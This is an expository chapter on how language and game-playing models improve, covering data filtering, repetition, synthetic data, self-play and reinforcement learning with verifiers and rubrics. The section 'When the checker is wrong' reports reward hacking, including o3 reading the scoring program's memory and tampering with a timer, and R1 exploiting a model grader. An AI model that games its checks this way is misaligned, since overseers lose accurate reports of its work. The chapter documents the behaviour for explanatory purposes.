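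The 2026 figures rule out a permanent plateau. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.115 below GPT-4.5's, four times the gain that GPT-4.5 had made over GPT-4o, and both companies' unreleased models have even lower losses. The critics could still be right that adding more parameters and more of the same text would not be enough, since Anthropic's compute figures suggest that much of the recent gain came from something else. To settle the question, a company would have to train models of several sizes with one year's methods and data, do the same with the next year's, and publish both scaling curves.

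## Choosing, filtering and running out of data

Scaling laws account for the number of training tokens but not their content. Most pretraining text comes from the web, and developers discard nearly everything they collect. Two companies with the same compute can end up with quite different models because they keep different pages.

### From 252.6 billion pages to three billion

Most companies keep the way they choose and prepare their training data secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its methods, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how it prepared the text for its language model of the same name. The team started with 252.6 billion pages that Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, collected between 2013 and 2024.

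| Step | What it removes | Share of pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | Spam and adult sites | 99% |
| Length | Very short and very long pages | 59% |
| Symbols | Pages with too few letters and digits | 37% |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat themselves a lot | 24% |
| Lines | Stock phrases such as "items in cart", and pages with nothing else | 21% |
| Language | Pages that are not in English | 19% |
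| Sentences | Pages with many odd sentences, such as ones full of capitals | 15% |
| Exact copies | All but one copy of each page | 5.1% |
| Near copies | All but the newest version | 3.9% |
| Repeated passages | Long passages that also occur elsewhere | 3.8% |
| Quality and topic | Low-scoring pages and part of the rest | 1.2% |

Before any of these steps, a program has to extract the text from each page's code and leave out menus and advertisements. *FLUX* (2026) describes a trade-off between keeping more text and keeping cleaner text. It also reports that one pipeline's better extractor gave it a clear lead, but most of that lead disappeared once the pipeline applied strict rules.

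The share of pages each step removes depends on the order of the steps. The language filter removes very few because the earlier rules had already removed most pages in other languages. Renting computers to run the rules and classifiers on all 252.6 billion pages cost about $11,300, roughly what Project Halo paid to encode one page of a chemistry textbook.

Finding near copies takes some mathematics, because 12.8 billion pages make about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. The program represents each page as the set of its five-token sequences. For two pages A and B, their similarity J is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

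$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A formula gives every sequence a random-looking number, and the program notes the lowest number on each page. The sequence with the lowest number overall could be any of those in A or B. Both pages have the same lowest number only if that sequence occurs in both, so the chance of a match is exactly J. The Olmo team used 26 groups of 11 such numbers and flagged two pages if all the numbers in any one group matched. The chance of that is

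$$P = 1 - (1 - J^{11})^{26}$$

which is 90% for pages with a similarity of 0.8 and about 1% for pages with a similarity of 0.5. The program then compares only the flagged pages directly.

### Who decides what is good

The last step depends most on human judgment. It uses a quality classifier, a small program that learns to tell good text from bad using examples that people choose. The Olmo team's good examples were chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and its bad examples were ordinary web pages. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer, whether or not it is true.

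The team divided the pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, dropped the lowest-quality 40% of each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. In small trials this worked better than keeping only the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50%. To choose the mix of topics, the team trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixes and calculated which mix would do best on its tests. This mix had much more science and software than the web does. Optimizing for mathematics tests alone gave a different mix, so the choice of tests also influences what the model is trained on.

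Simple rules can also remove useful pages. One common rule drops pages in which letters make up less than 80% of the characters, which removes many pages full of formulas. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) lowered the minimum to 26%, relaxed or dropped seven other rules, and exempted pages on mathematics, science and programming. Their rules kept 87.3% of pages, while the usual ones would have kept 32.6%. A classifier then removed about a third of what was left.

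The team, from the Chinese company Meituan, trained 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens from its own corpus and from four public ones. Training on its own corpus gave an average score of 48.1% on ten tests, compared with 46.3% for DCLM, the best of the public corpora. Most of the gain came from MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. The comparison covers the whole pipeline, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the looser rules.

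Developers also disagree about duplicates. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, treats copies as a sign that people found a page worth copying. Its developers repeat a page three times if the crawl contains two to five copies and ten times if it contains more than 1,000. They chose these numbers by rule of thumb and a few small experiments. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM, reports that its corpus still contains many duplicates without apparent harm.

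### Twelve times from data, four times from models

Patel and Han measured how much models have gained from better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public corpus, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora. The 2019 corpus contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 corpus is far larger, and its developers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

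Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. If a model needs 10¹⁹ operations to reach a certain score with the old corpus and 10¹⁸ with the new one, the new corpus reduces the operations needed by a factor of ten. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvements in data gave a reduction by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in models gave a factor of 3.7.

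With both the recipe and the corpus of 2025, the saving was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times in all, far below the 44 times (12.0 × 3.7) that multiplying the two separate savings would give. The value of a corpus also depends on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, medical papers and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 corpus, probably because the tests use ordinary English prose.

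Patel and Han warn that their models are very small, and that bad text may do less harm to a large model, which has more capacity to spare. Their measure also undervalues changes to the model that save nothing at 10¹⁹ operations but keep a much larger run from failing. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* had already suggested that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data.

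### When unfiltered text wins

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tests data filtering when a developer has little text and plenty of compute. It applies five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

| Filter | Text kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
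| RefinedWeb: these three and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM: RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections. The model with 15 million parameters did better with any of the four looser filters than with the whole sample, and this showed no sign of changing with more training. From 330 million parameters up, models trained long enough did better with the whole sample than with any of the five filters. The best result came from the largest model in this test, with a billion parameters, trained on unfiltered text.

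2.1% of 670 million tokens is only 14 million, which may be too few to train a model. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave the DCLM version 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had, but the whole sample still gave better results.

They also added deliberately bad text of two kinds. The first was random strings from a list of 10,000 invented words. These hurt small models, but the harm shrank as the models grew. The second was additional web pages with their words in random order. For a model with 330 million parameters, adding this shuffled text, in amounts up to several times that of the real text, eventually lowered the loss. A shuffled page about sailing still has "harbor" and "boat" close together, and Word2Vec showed how much a program can learn just from which words appear near each other. The shuffled text did harm predictions of the first word on a page, since the model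 can't yet tell whether the page is shuffled.

A simplified model explains why size matters. Suppose text contains several unrelated patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the model has room for r of them. Training keeps the strongest, and the avoidable error that remains is

$$\sum_{j > r} \sigma_j^2$$

Suppose a junk pattern has a strength of 3 and two useful ones have strengths of 2 and 1. A model with room for two patterns learns the junk and the stronger useful pattern, leaving an error of 1² = 1. Filtering out the junk makes room for both useful patterns. A model with room for three learns them all, so the filter doesn't help. Real networks aren't this simple, but the experiments are consistent with this explanation.

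False statements pose a different problem because they contradict the useful text. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn the error. They used GPT-5 mini to check web pages on four subjects from MMLU. In each subject, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. This is reassuring for textbook facts, but the search was brief, and the ratio might be worse for rumors or medical advice.

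### Two answers to two questions

The experiments differ in how much text was available, which explains why their results seem to conflict. Patel and Han's models could train on only part of a large corpus, so choosing the best part helped. Mohri and colleagues' models could train on all of their text many times, so filtering mainly left them with less new material.

The more text there is, the more compute it takes before the filter becomes a handicap. The model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to beat RefinedWeb. That takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, within the range Patel and Han tested. With a sample of 10 billion tokens, the same model needed about ten passes, or 100 billion tokens in total.

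Mohri and colleagues used such crossing points to estimate the compute at which unfiltered data would beat RefinedWeb's filter on a pool of 240 trillion tokens, essentially all of Common Crawl before 2023. Two methods gave about 10³⁰ operations, a thousand times the outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra and ten thousand times the ceiling for most Claude models of 2026. With four passes through the pool, that much compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since the pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample they tested.

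Filtering should therefore still be worthwhile for every current model, though how strict a filter should be depends on the compute budget. Developers with more compute should loosen their filters, as Meituan's team did, before they consider dropping them.

### How much text is left

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how long the supply of public text would last. In the first version, they predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. They moved the date back in the 2024 revision, partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as useful as books and other selected sources.

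The revised estimate starts with about 250 billion pages in Google's index. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. A calculation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% to 40% of this is good enough to use and that developers can usefully train on it a few times. The result is equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens of fresh text.

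The largest training sets had around 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 15 × 2.4⁴ ≈ 500 trillion by 2028. Villalobos and colleagues accordingly put the median date for running out of data at 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, the date comes about a year earlier.

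The forecast assumes that by then the largest run will use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly fifty times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If companies keep improving their models without much larger runs, as Anthropic has, the stock will last longer.

Social media and messaging apps may hold another two quadrillion tokens of private text, but at the old growth rate even that would delay running out of text by only a year and a half, and using it would be a serious breach of privacy. Paying ten million people to type full time would produce only about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so companies buy expert writing only for particular skills.

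### Reading the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) sums up their result: about four passes are nearly as good as new text, gains continue until about 16, and after 40 there are none. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains the idea behind their formula, which replaces the number of tokens with "effective data". For U unique tokens and R repetitions after the first pass,

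$$\hat{D} = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

The constant R* sets how fast repetition loses its value. Muennighoff's team found it to be about 15.

| Passes through the text | Worth this many passes of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

In this formula, repetition never makes a model worse. In practice it can, because a network with many parameters and little text starts to memorize, and its loss on new text rises. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for this. It separates the number of unique examples, D, from the total number seen in training, T:

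$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\frac{h}{1 + h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + \frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}$$

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, while E and N mean the same as in Chinchilla's formula. The terms of h stand for too few parameters, too little training, and too many parameters for the available data. Adding parameters shrinks the first term but increases the last, so for any fixed collection, enlarging the model beyond a certain size makes it worse, however long it trains. In experiments with 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, that size was about 250,000 parameters.

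Bryant and Liu tested the formula on nine sets of results, five of them from earlier work on language models. They used it to predict runs with more compute or data than it had been fitted to, and it had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons. A company can use it to decide how to split its spending between new data and extra passes. But its constants, like Chinchilla's, hold for only one way of training. Mohri and colleagues, who tuned their settings for heavy repetition, still saw improvements after far more than 40 passes in some runs.

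### Text written by models

Synthetic data is training data that a model or program produces. The Olmo team used two methods to make synthetic mathematics data. In the first, a model wrote 100 new problems for each problem in an existing collection, solved them in computer code, and then rewrote the solutions as explanations or as conversations between two students. In the second, a model rewrote existing web pages more clearly.

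The team tested several such collections by continuing a model's training on an even mix of each collection and web text. SwallowMath, a rewritten version of mathematics pages, raised the score on school problems by 6.7 points per billion tokens of training, compared with 2.2 for the original pages. The true difference is probably somewhat smaller, because the model trained on the original pages for longer and returns diminish. The new problems with code solutions did best, at 25 points per billion tokens, but there were only 0.24 billion tokens of them, so the actual gain was about 6 points. Scores on MMLU fell slightly.

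Rewriting can also replace some repetition. In its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared ten passes through a set of factual texts with one pass through ten rewritten versions. The model answered about 24% of short factual questions correctly after training on the repeated texts and 29% after training on the rewritten ones. Rewriting shows the model the same facts in different words, without adding new facts.

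Other laboratories put synthetic text into the main stage of pretraining. K2-V2's mix includes a category of synthetic questions and answers, and about 30% of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus is model-generated. In Meituan's comparison, Nemotron-CC averaged 45.7%, close to DCLM's 46.3%. The Olmo team saved such material for a short later stage, partly because it raises test scores so much that it would confuse comparisons of other data. The leading companies publish much less about their methods, and Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, so its contribution to the best models is unknown.

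The main danger of training models on other models' output is model collapse, in which the models become steadily more uniform and less realistic. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2023. Suppose the word "halyard" occurs once in a corpus of 1,000 words, and a model learns its frequency perfectly and generates 1,000 new words. The chance that "halyard" is missing from them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If it is missing, a model trained only on the new text cannot recover it. After enough generations, most rare words will disappear through sampling alone, even if every model learns the word frequencies in its training data perfectly.

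Collapse therefore happens only when each generation trains mostly on the previous one's output and nothing restores what is lost. If the developers keep the original corpus in the mix, every new model trains on at least one example of "halyard". Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which mixing in human text or making the synthetic text more varied reduced the damage. Rewriting web pages once and keeping the originals in the corpus is far from the conditions that produce collapse.

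Accidental additions to the corpus are harder to control. By early 2024, OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, and some of that ends up on the web. Mohri and colleagues' pool predates 2023, so it contains little machine-generated text, and they leave open whether more would do harm.

Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check an answer before a model trains on it. A model that solves a problem only one time in ten can still produce good training data if a checker discards the nine failed attempts. Banko and Brill's program had no such check when it trained on its own labels.

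## Learning by trial: chess, Go and tasks that can be checked

A check that discards wrong answers before training can also guide the training itself. Board games best show how much this can achieve, because their rules determine who won. Developers also removed human knowledge from their game programs piece by piece and measured how well each version played.

### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. The usual explanation is speed, and in his essay Sutton treats the match as a victory for massive search. Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches.

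Its basic method was alpha-beta search. Suppose the first move it considers for White leads, after Black's best reply, to a position worth 0.3 pawns to White. If the program then finds a reply to a second move that leaves White a pawn behind, it can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because that reply already makes the second move worse than the first.

But no computer can search most positions to the end of the game, so the program needs a formula that estimates who is ahead. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a formula with about 8,000 features, most of which people designed and tuned by hand. For example, a rook got a bonus for being on a file that its own pawns didn't block, and about half that bonus if the blocking pawn could clear the way by capturing an enemy pawn. This refinement was critical in the second game of the match, which Deep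 Blue won.

An earlier version had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The team decided that the program's search was good enough and spent the vast majority of the time before the rematch on its evaluation. They added features to fix mistakes seen in the 1996 games and in practice games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin and three other grandmasters also prepared about 4,000 opening positions. Automatic tuning of one group of weights, those for the pawns sheltering the king, showed that the hand-set values had been too low.

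Deep Blue combined a very fast search with extensive hand-written chess knowledge. The team more than doubled the number of chips between the matches, so we can't tell from the results how much each part contributed.

### Stockfish drops its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish, a free chess program, used the same combination for years. Its evaluation multiplied each hand-designed feature by a weight and added up the results, as the image classifiers of 2010 did with visual words. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network that could evaluate positions instead. The network takes basic facts about the position as input, and only part of its calculation has to be repeated after each move, so it is fast enough for a deep search.

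Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast test games between the two versions. The network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which is 63% of the points. Chess players convert such results into Elo ratings, where a lead of d points predicts a score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so 63% corresponds to a lead of about 93 points. The network had trained on scores from moderately deep searches of millions of positions. In the early days these searches probably relied on the hand-written evaluation, so human knowledge still reached the network through its training data.

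In 2024 Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. Two years later, Stockfish 18 added new network inputs that indicate which pieces are under threat. People designed these inputs, as they had the old features. The network's training data now includes over 100 billion positions scored by Lc0, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Programmers still write and refine Stockfish's search by hand.

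### AlphaGo starts from human games

Go was harder for this approach. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation formula. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned one.

The team first trained a network to predict strong amateurs' moves, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. The team then trained another network on 30 million games of self-play to predict the winner from a given position.

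Most of AlphaGo's input came directly from the rules, such as the color of each stone. One designed feature calculated the outcome of a "ladder", a chase in which one player threatens to capture a growing chain of stones. With only the board and the recent moves as input, the network's accuracy at predicting human moves fell from 57.0% to 55.7%. Even small gains in accuracy made a large difference to playing strength.

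AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo's search worked better with a network trained to imitate human moves than with a stronger network that had beaten the first in direct play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the stronger network had learned to concentrate on one.

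### Self-play, step by step

AlphaGo Zero, the next major version, started with random parameters and was trained without human games or a ladder feature. For any position, its single network gives a probability for each move and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play to a position it has not yet evaluated, asks the network for the value there, and uses it to update the averages of the moves that led to it. At every step the program picks the move a with the highest

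$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has tried move A eight times, with an average value of 0.1, and move B once, with a value of 0.3. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. With c = 1, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.3 and B scores 0.3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.9, so the next simulation tries B.

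By the end, A might have 480 visits and B 1,120. The program chooses its move in proportion to these visits early in the game, and later simply takes the most visited one. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules give the winner, z, as 1 or −1. Training then lowers the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where v and p are the network's value and probabilities, and π is each move's share of the visits, here 0.3 and 0.7. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) If v was 0.1 and this player won, the first term is 0.81. The second is 0.79, and it would fall to 0.61, its minimum, if the network gave the moves probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7.

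The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training brings the first guess closer to the search's result, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds stronger moves, and the cycle repeats.

### A hundred games to none

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run trained a larger network for 40 days. The ratings in the table come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

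| Version | Human games and designed features | Elo rating | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 | 60–0 online against leading professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The 100–0 result overstates the benefit of removing human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better architecture. When the team trained old and new designs on the same data, two changes to the network each added about 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it used the same architecture and learning method but started from human games. The team also trained AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human moves alone. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one beat it within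 a day of training.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually played them less often than some that professionals had never played. But it learned ladders only late in training, although they are among the first things a human beginner learns.

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that people still supplied. The program knew the rules, and its network had the grid structure of the board. It also trained on rotated and mirrored positions, since rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference in Go. The AlphaGo team had tried building this symmetry into the network's filters, but doing so made large networks perform worse.

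The scoring rules for Go had to be exact. Under the usual human rules, players can stop while some borders are still open, because both can see who owns which territory. A program that plays at random has no way to determine this, so AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result for any final position.

Self-play also needs fast simulation. If a game lasts 200 moves, 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move require about 1.6 trillion simulations. A robot that had to try each move in the real world might manage one a second, and would then need about 50,000 years.

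### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without the rotated and mirrored copies. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Stockfish still used a hand-written evaluation, and it searched 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. Both programs had a fixed minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions. Although the method was general, each trained network was specific to its game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

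MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), searches without using the rules of the game. A trained network turns the board into a list of numbers, then uses that list and a possible move to predict the next list. It also predicts the best move and the winner. The list doesn't have to describe the board, as long as it leads to good predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly better in Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari games, for which AlphaZero's method would have needed a simulator.

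MuZero still depended on the rules outside its search. It got the legal moves at each turn, and the winner, from the real game. Schrittwieser and colleagues also gave it the last 100 chess positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly. They could only have known to do this from the rules of chess. MuZero did not need less practice either, training on 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play.

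### Rewarding correct answers

A language model has no opponent to beat, but on some tasks a program called a verifier can check its answer. The verifier may compare a number with the known solution or run code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with a verifier samples several answers to the same problem, checks them and makes the correct ones more likely.

Suppose a ferry leaves at 9:40 and the crossing takes 85 minutes. Asked when it arrives, a model produces four answers: 11:05, 10:25, 11:15 and 10:65. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares each reward with the average of its group:

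$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answer, including the reasoning before the result, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones. Nobody marks which steps were right or wrong. If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct one would have gotten only 0.58, so a correct answer gets more weight when it is rare.

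If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek sampled a group of 16 answers per question. A model that is right 10% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 81% of such groups, but one that is right 1% of the time will do so in only 15%.

DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero from a pretrained model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The reward depended only on the final answer and on whether the model used a simple format to separate that answer from its reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model produced about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to go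 back over its own steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but people preferred the result.

### New abilities or better aim?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. One test is to have the model try each problem many times, both before and after training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study in which training raised success on the first try but often did not increase, and sometimes reduced, the number of problems the model could solve given many tries.

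This can happen with just two problems. Suppose the pretrained model solves one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Its average success rate on the first try is 15.5%, but with 256 tries it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second. Training might raise the first to 90% and lower the second to zero, because the model rarely found a correct answer to it. The average on the first try is then 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, however many tries it gets.

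*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless argues that a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond this limit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that a model can do this by practicing the parts of a task it sometimes gets right, then combining them into solutions it could not produce before. If a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a thousand attempts. Raising its success rate on each step to 90% raises its success rate on the whole proof to about 35%, which in practice is a new ability even though no single step is new. The earlier result is therefore best read as a limit of one way of training, and it depends heavily on which problems the model practices.

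### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the strongest case for training on checkable tasks, because proof checkers can verify the results. In Lean, the best-known proof checker, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. This check is just as reliable when the proof is very long or strange.

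OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents an unreleased model's solutions to ten open problems. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at the price of one of OpenAI's public models. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

The company released far more on October 6, when it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The model received only one prompt for most of the problems,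 according to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *New Math from OpenAI*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, puts the compute for each result at about three hours' use of ChatGPT Pro.

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project, a blog on formal mathematics. OpenAI warned that some of the results it had not formalized might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts within a day. That is very few, but a mathematician has to spend time finding such errors, whereas Lean checks formalized proofs automatically.

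The results can't show how much of the model's performance came from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining. The model needed text and problems written by people. Mathematicians had spent decades working out which questions were worth asking, and people had written Lean's rules and much of its library of definitions.

AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games because even two random players produce a winner, so it could learn from its first game. A language model with random parameters would almost never write a valid proof. If it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would produce a particular 20-token proof about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Pretraining on human text makes the first successes likely enough for a verifier to reward. Silver and Sutton expect an "era of experience", in which AI systems learn mostly from their own actions, but language models still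 start from what people have written.

### When the checker is wrong

Training strengthens whatever passes the check. Suppose a test suite tries a sorting program on only three lists, and one of four sampled programs stores the three correct outputs instead of sorting. If the other three programs fail, this one gets the full 1.73.

METR measured this kind of exploitation in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at research-engineering tasks, or 30%. On one task, it was supposed to write a fast program but instead searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that, and interfered with the timer. On a larger set of tasks, where models usually couldn't see the scoring code, the rate was 0.7%. METR tested a finished model, so its figures don't show directly what happened in training, but reinforcement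 learning with faulty checks is a likely source of the behavior.

Even Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A model asked for a number x other than 5 such that x − 5 = 0 could answer 3, and Lean would accept the proof. Someone who knows the mathematics has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

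A check on the final answer can also reward bad reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when researchers cut its written reasoning short. If the answer hardly changes, it depended little on the reasoning. Rewarding models only for correct answers did not ensure that the reasoning affected the answer, or that another model could work out the answer from it.

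Most tasks have no exact checker. Developers often have another model grade the answers, sometimes against a written rubric, but such graders are easier to fool. DeepSeek avoided them when it trained R1 on mathematics and code. It needed one to make R1 more helpful in general conversation, but used it only for the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because R1 began to exploit the grader when trained with it for longer.

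## What developers still write down

DeepSeek could use a program to check R1's mathematics, but no program can check whether medical advice is sound. For tasks like giving medical advice, people have to write down what a good answer contains. They also write down how a model should behave and go about its work, and they still invent most of the methods used to train it.

### Marking schemes as rewards

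A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

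A language model turned this reference answer into seven criteria. The table lists them with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave each category, and shows how two invented answers score on them. Answer A includes the calculation and recommends all 780 units. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
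| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that the case is severe and needs caution | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
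| Warns about correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | Yes |

A second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. With wⱼ for the weights and cⱼ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A gets 2.4/5.3 = 0.45 and B gets 3.6/5.3 = 0.68. Training then compares each reward with the average for its group, as DeepSeek's method does. This usually favors B, but A still gets almost half marks despite its dangerous dose, and training makes A more likely if the other answers in the group are worse. An exact verifier is a rubric with a single criterion, and one that checked only the dose would have given A zero.

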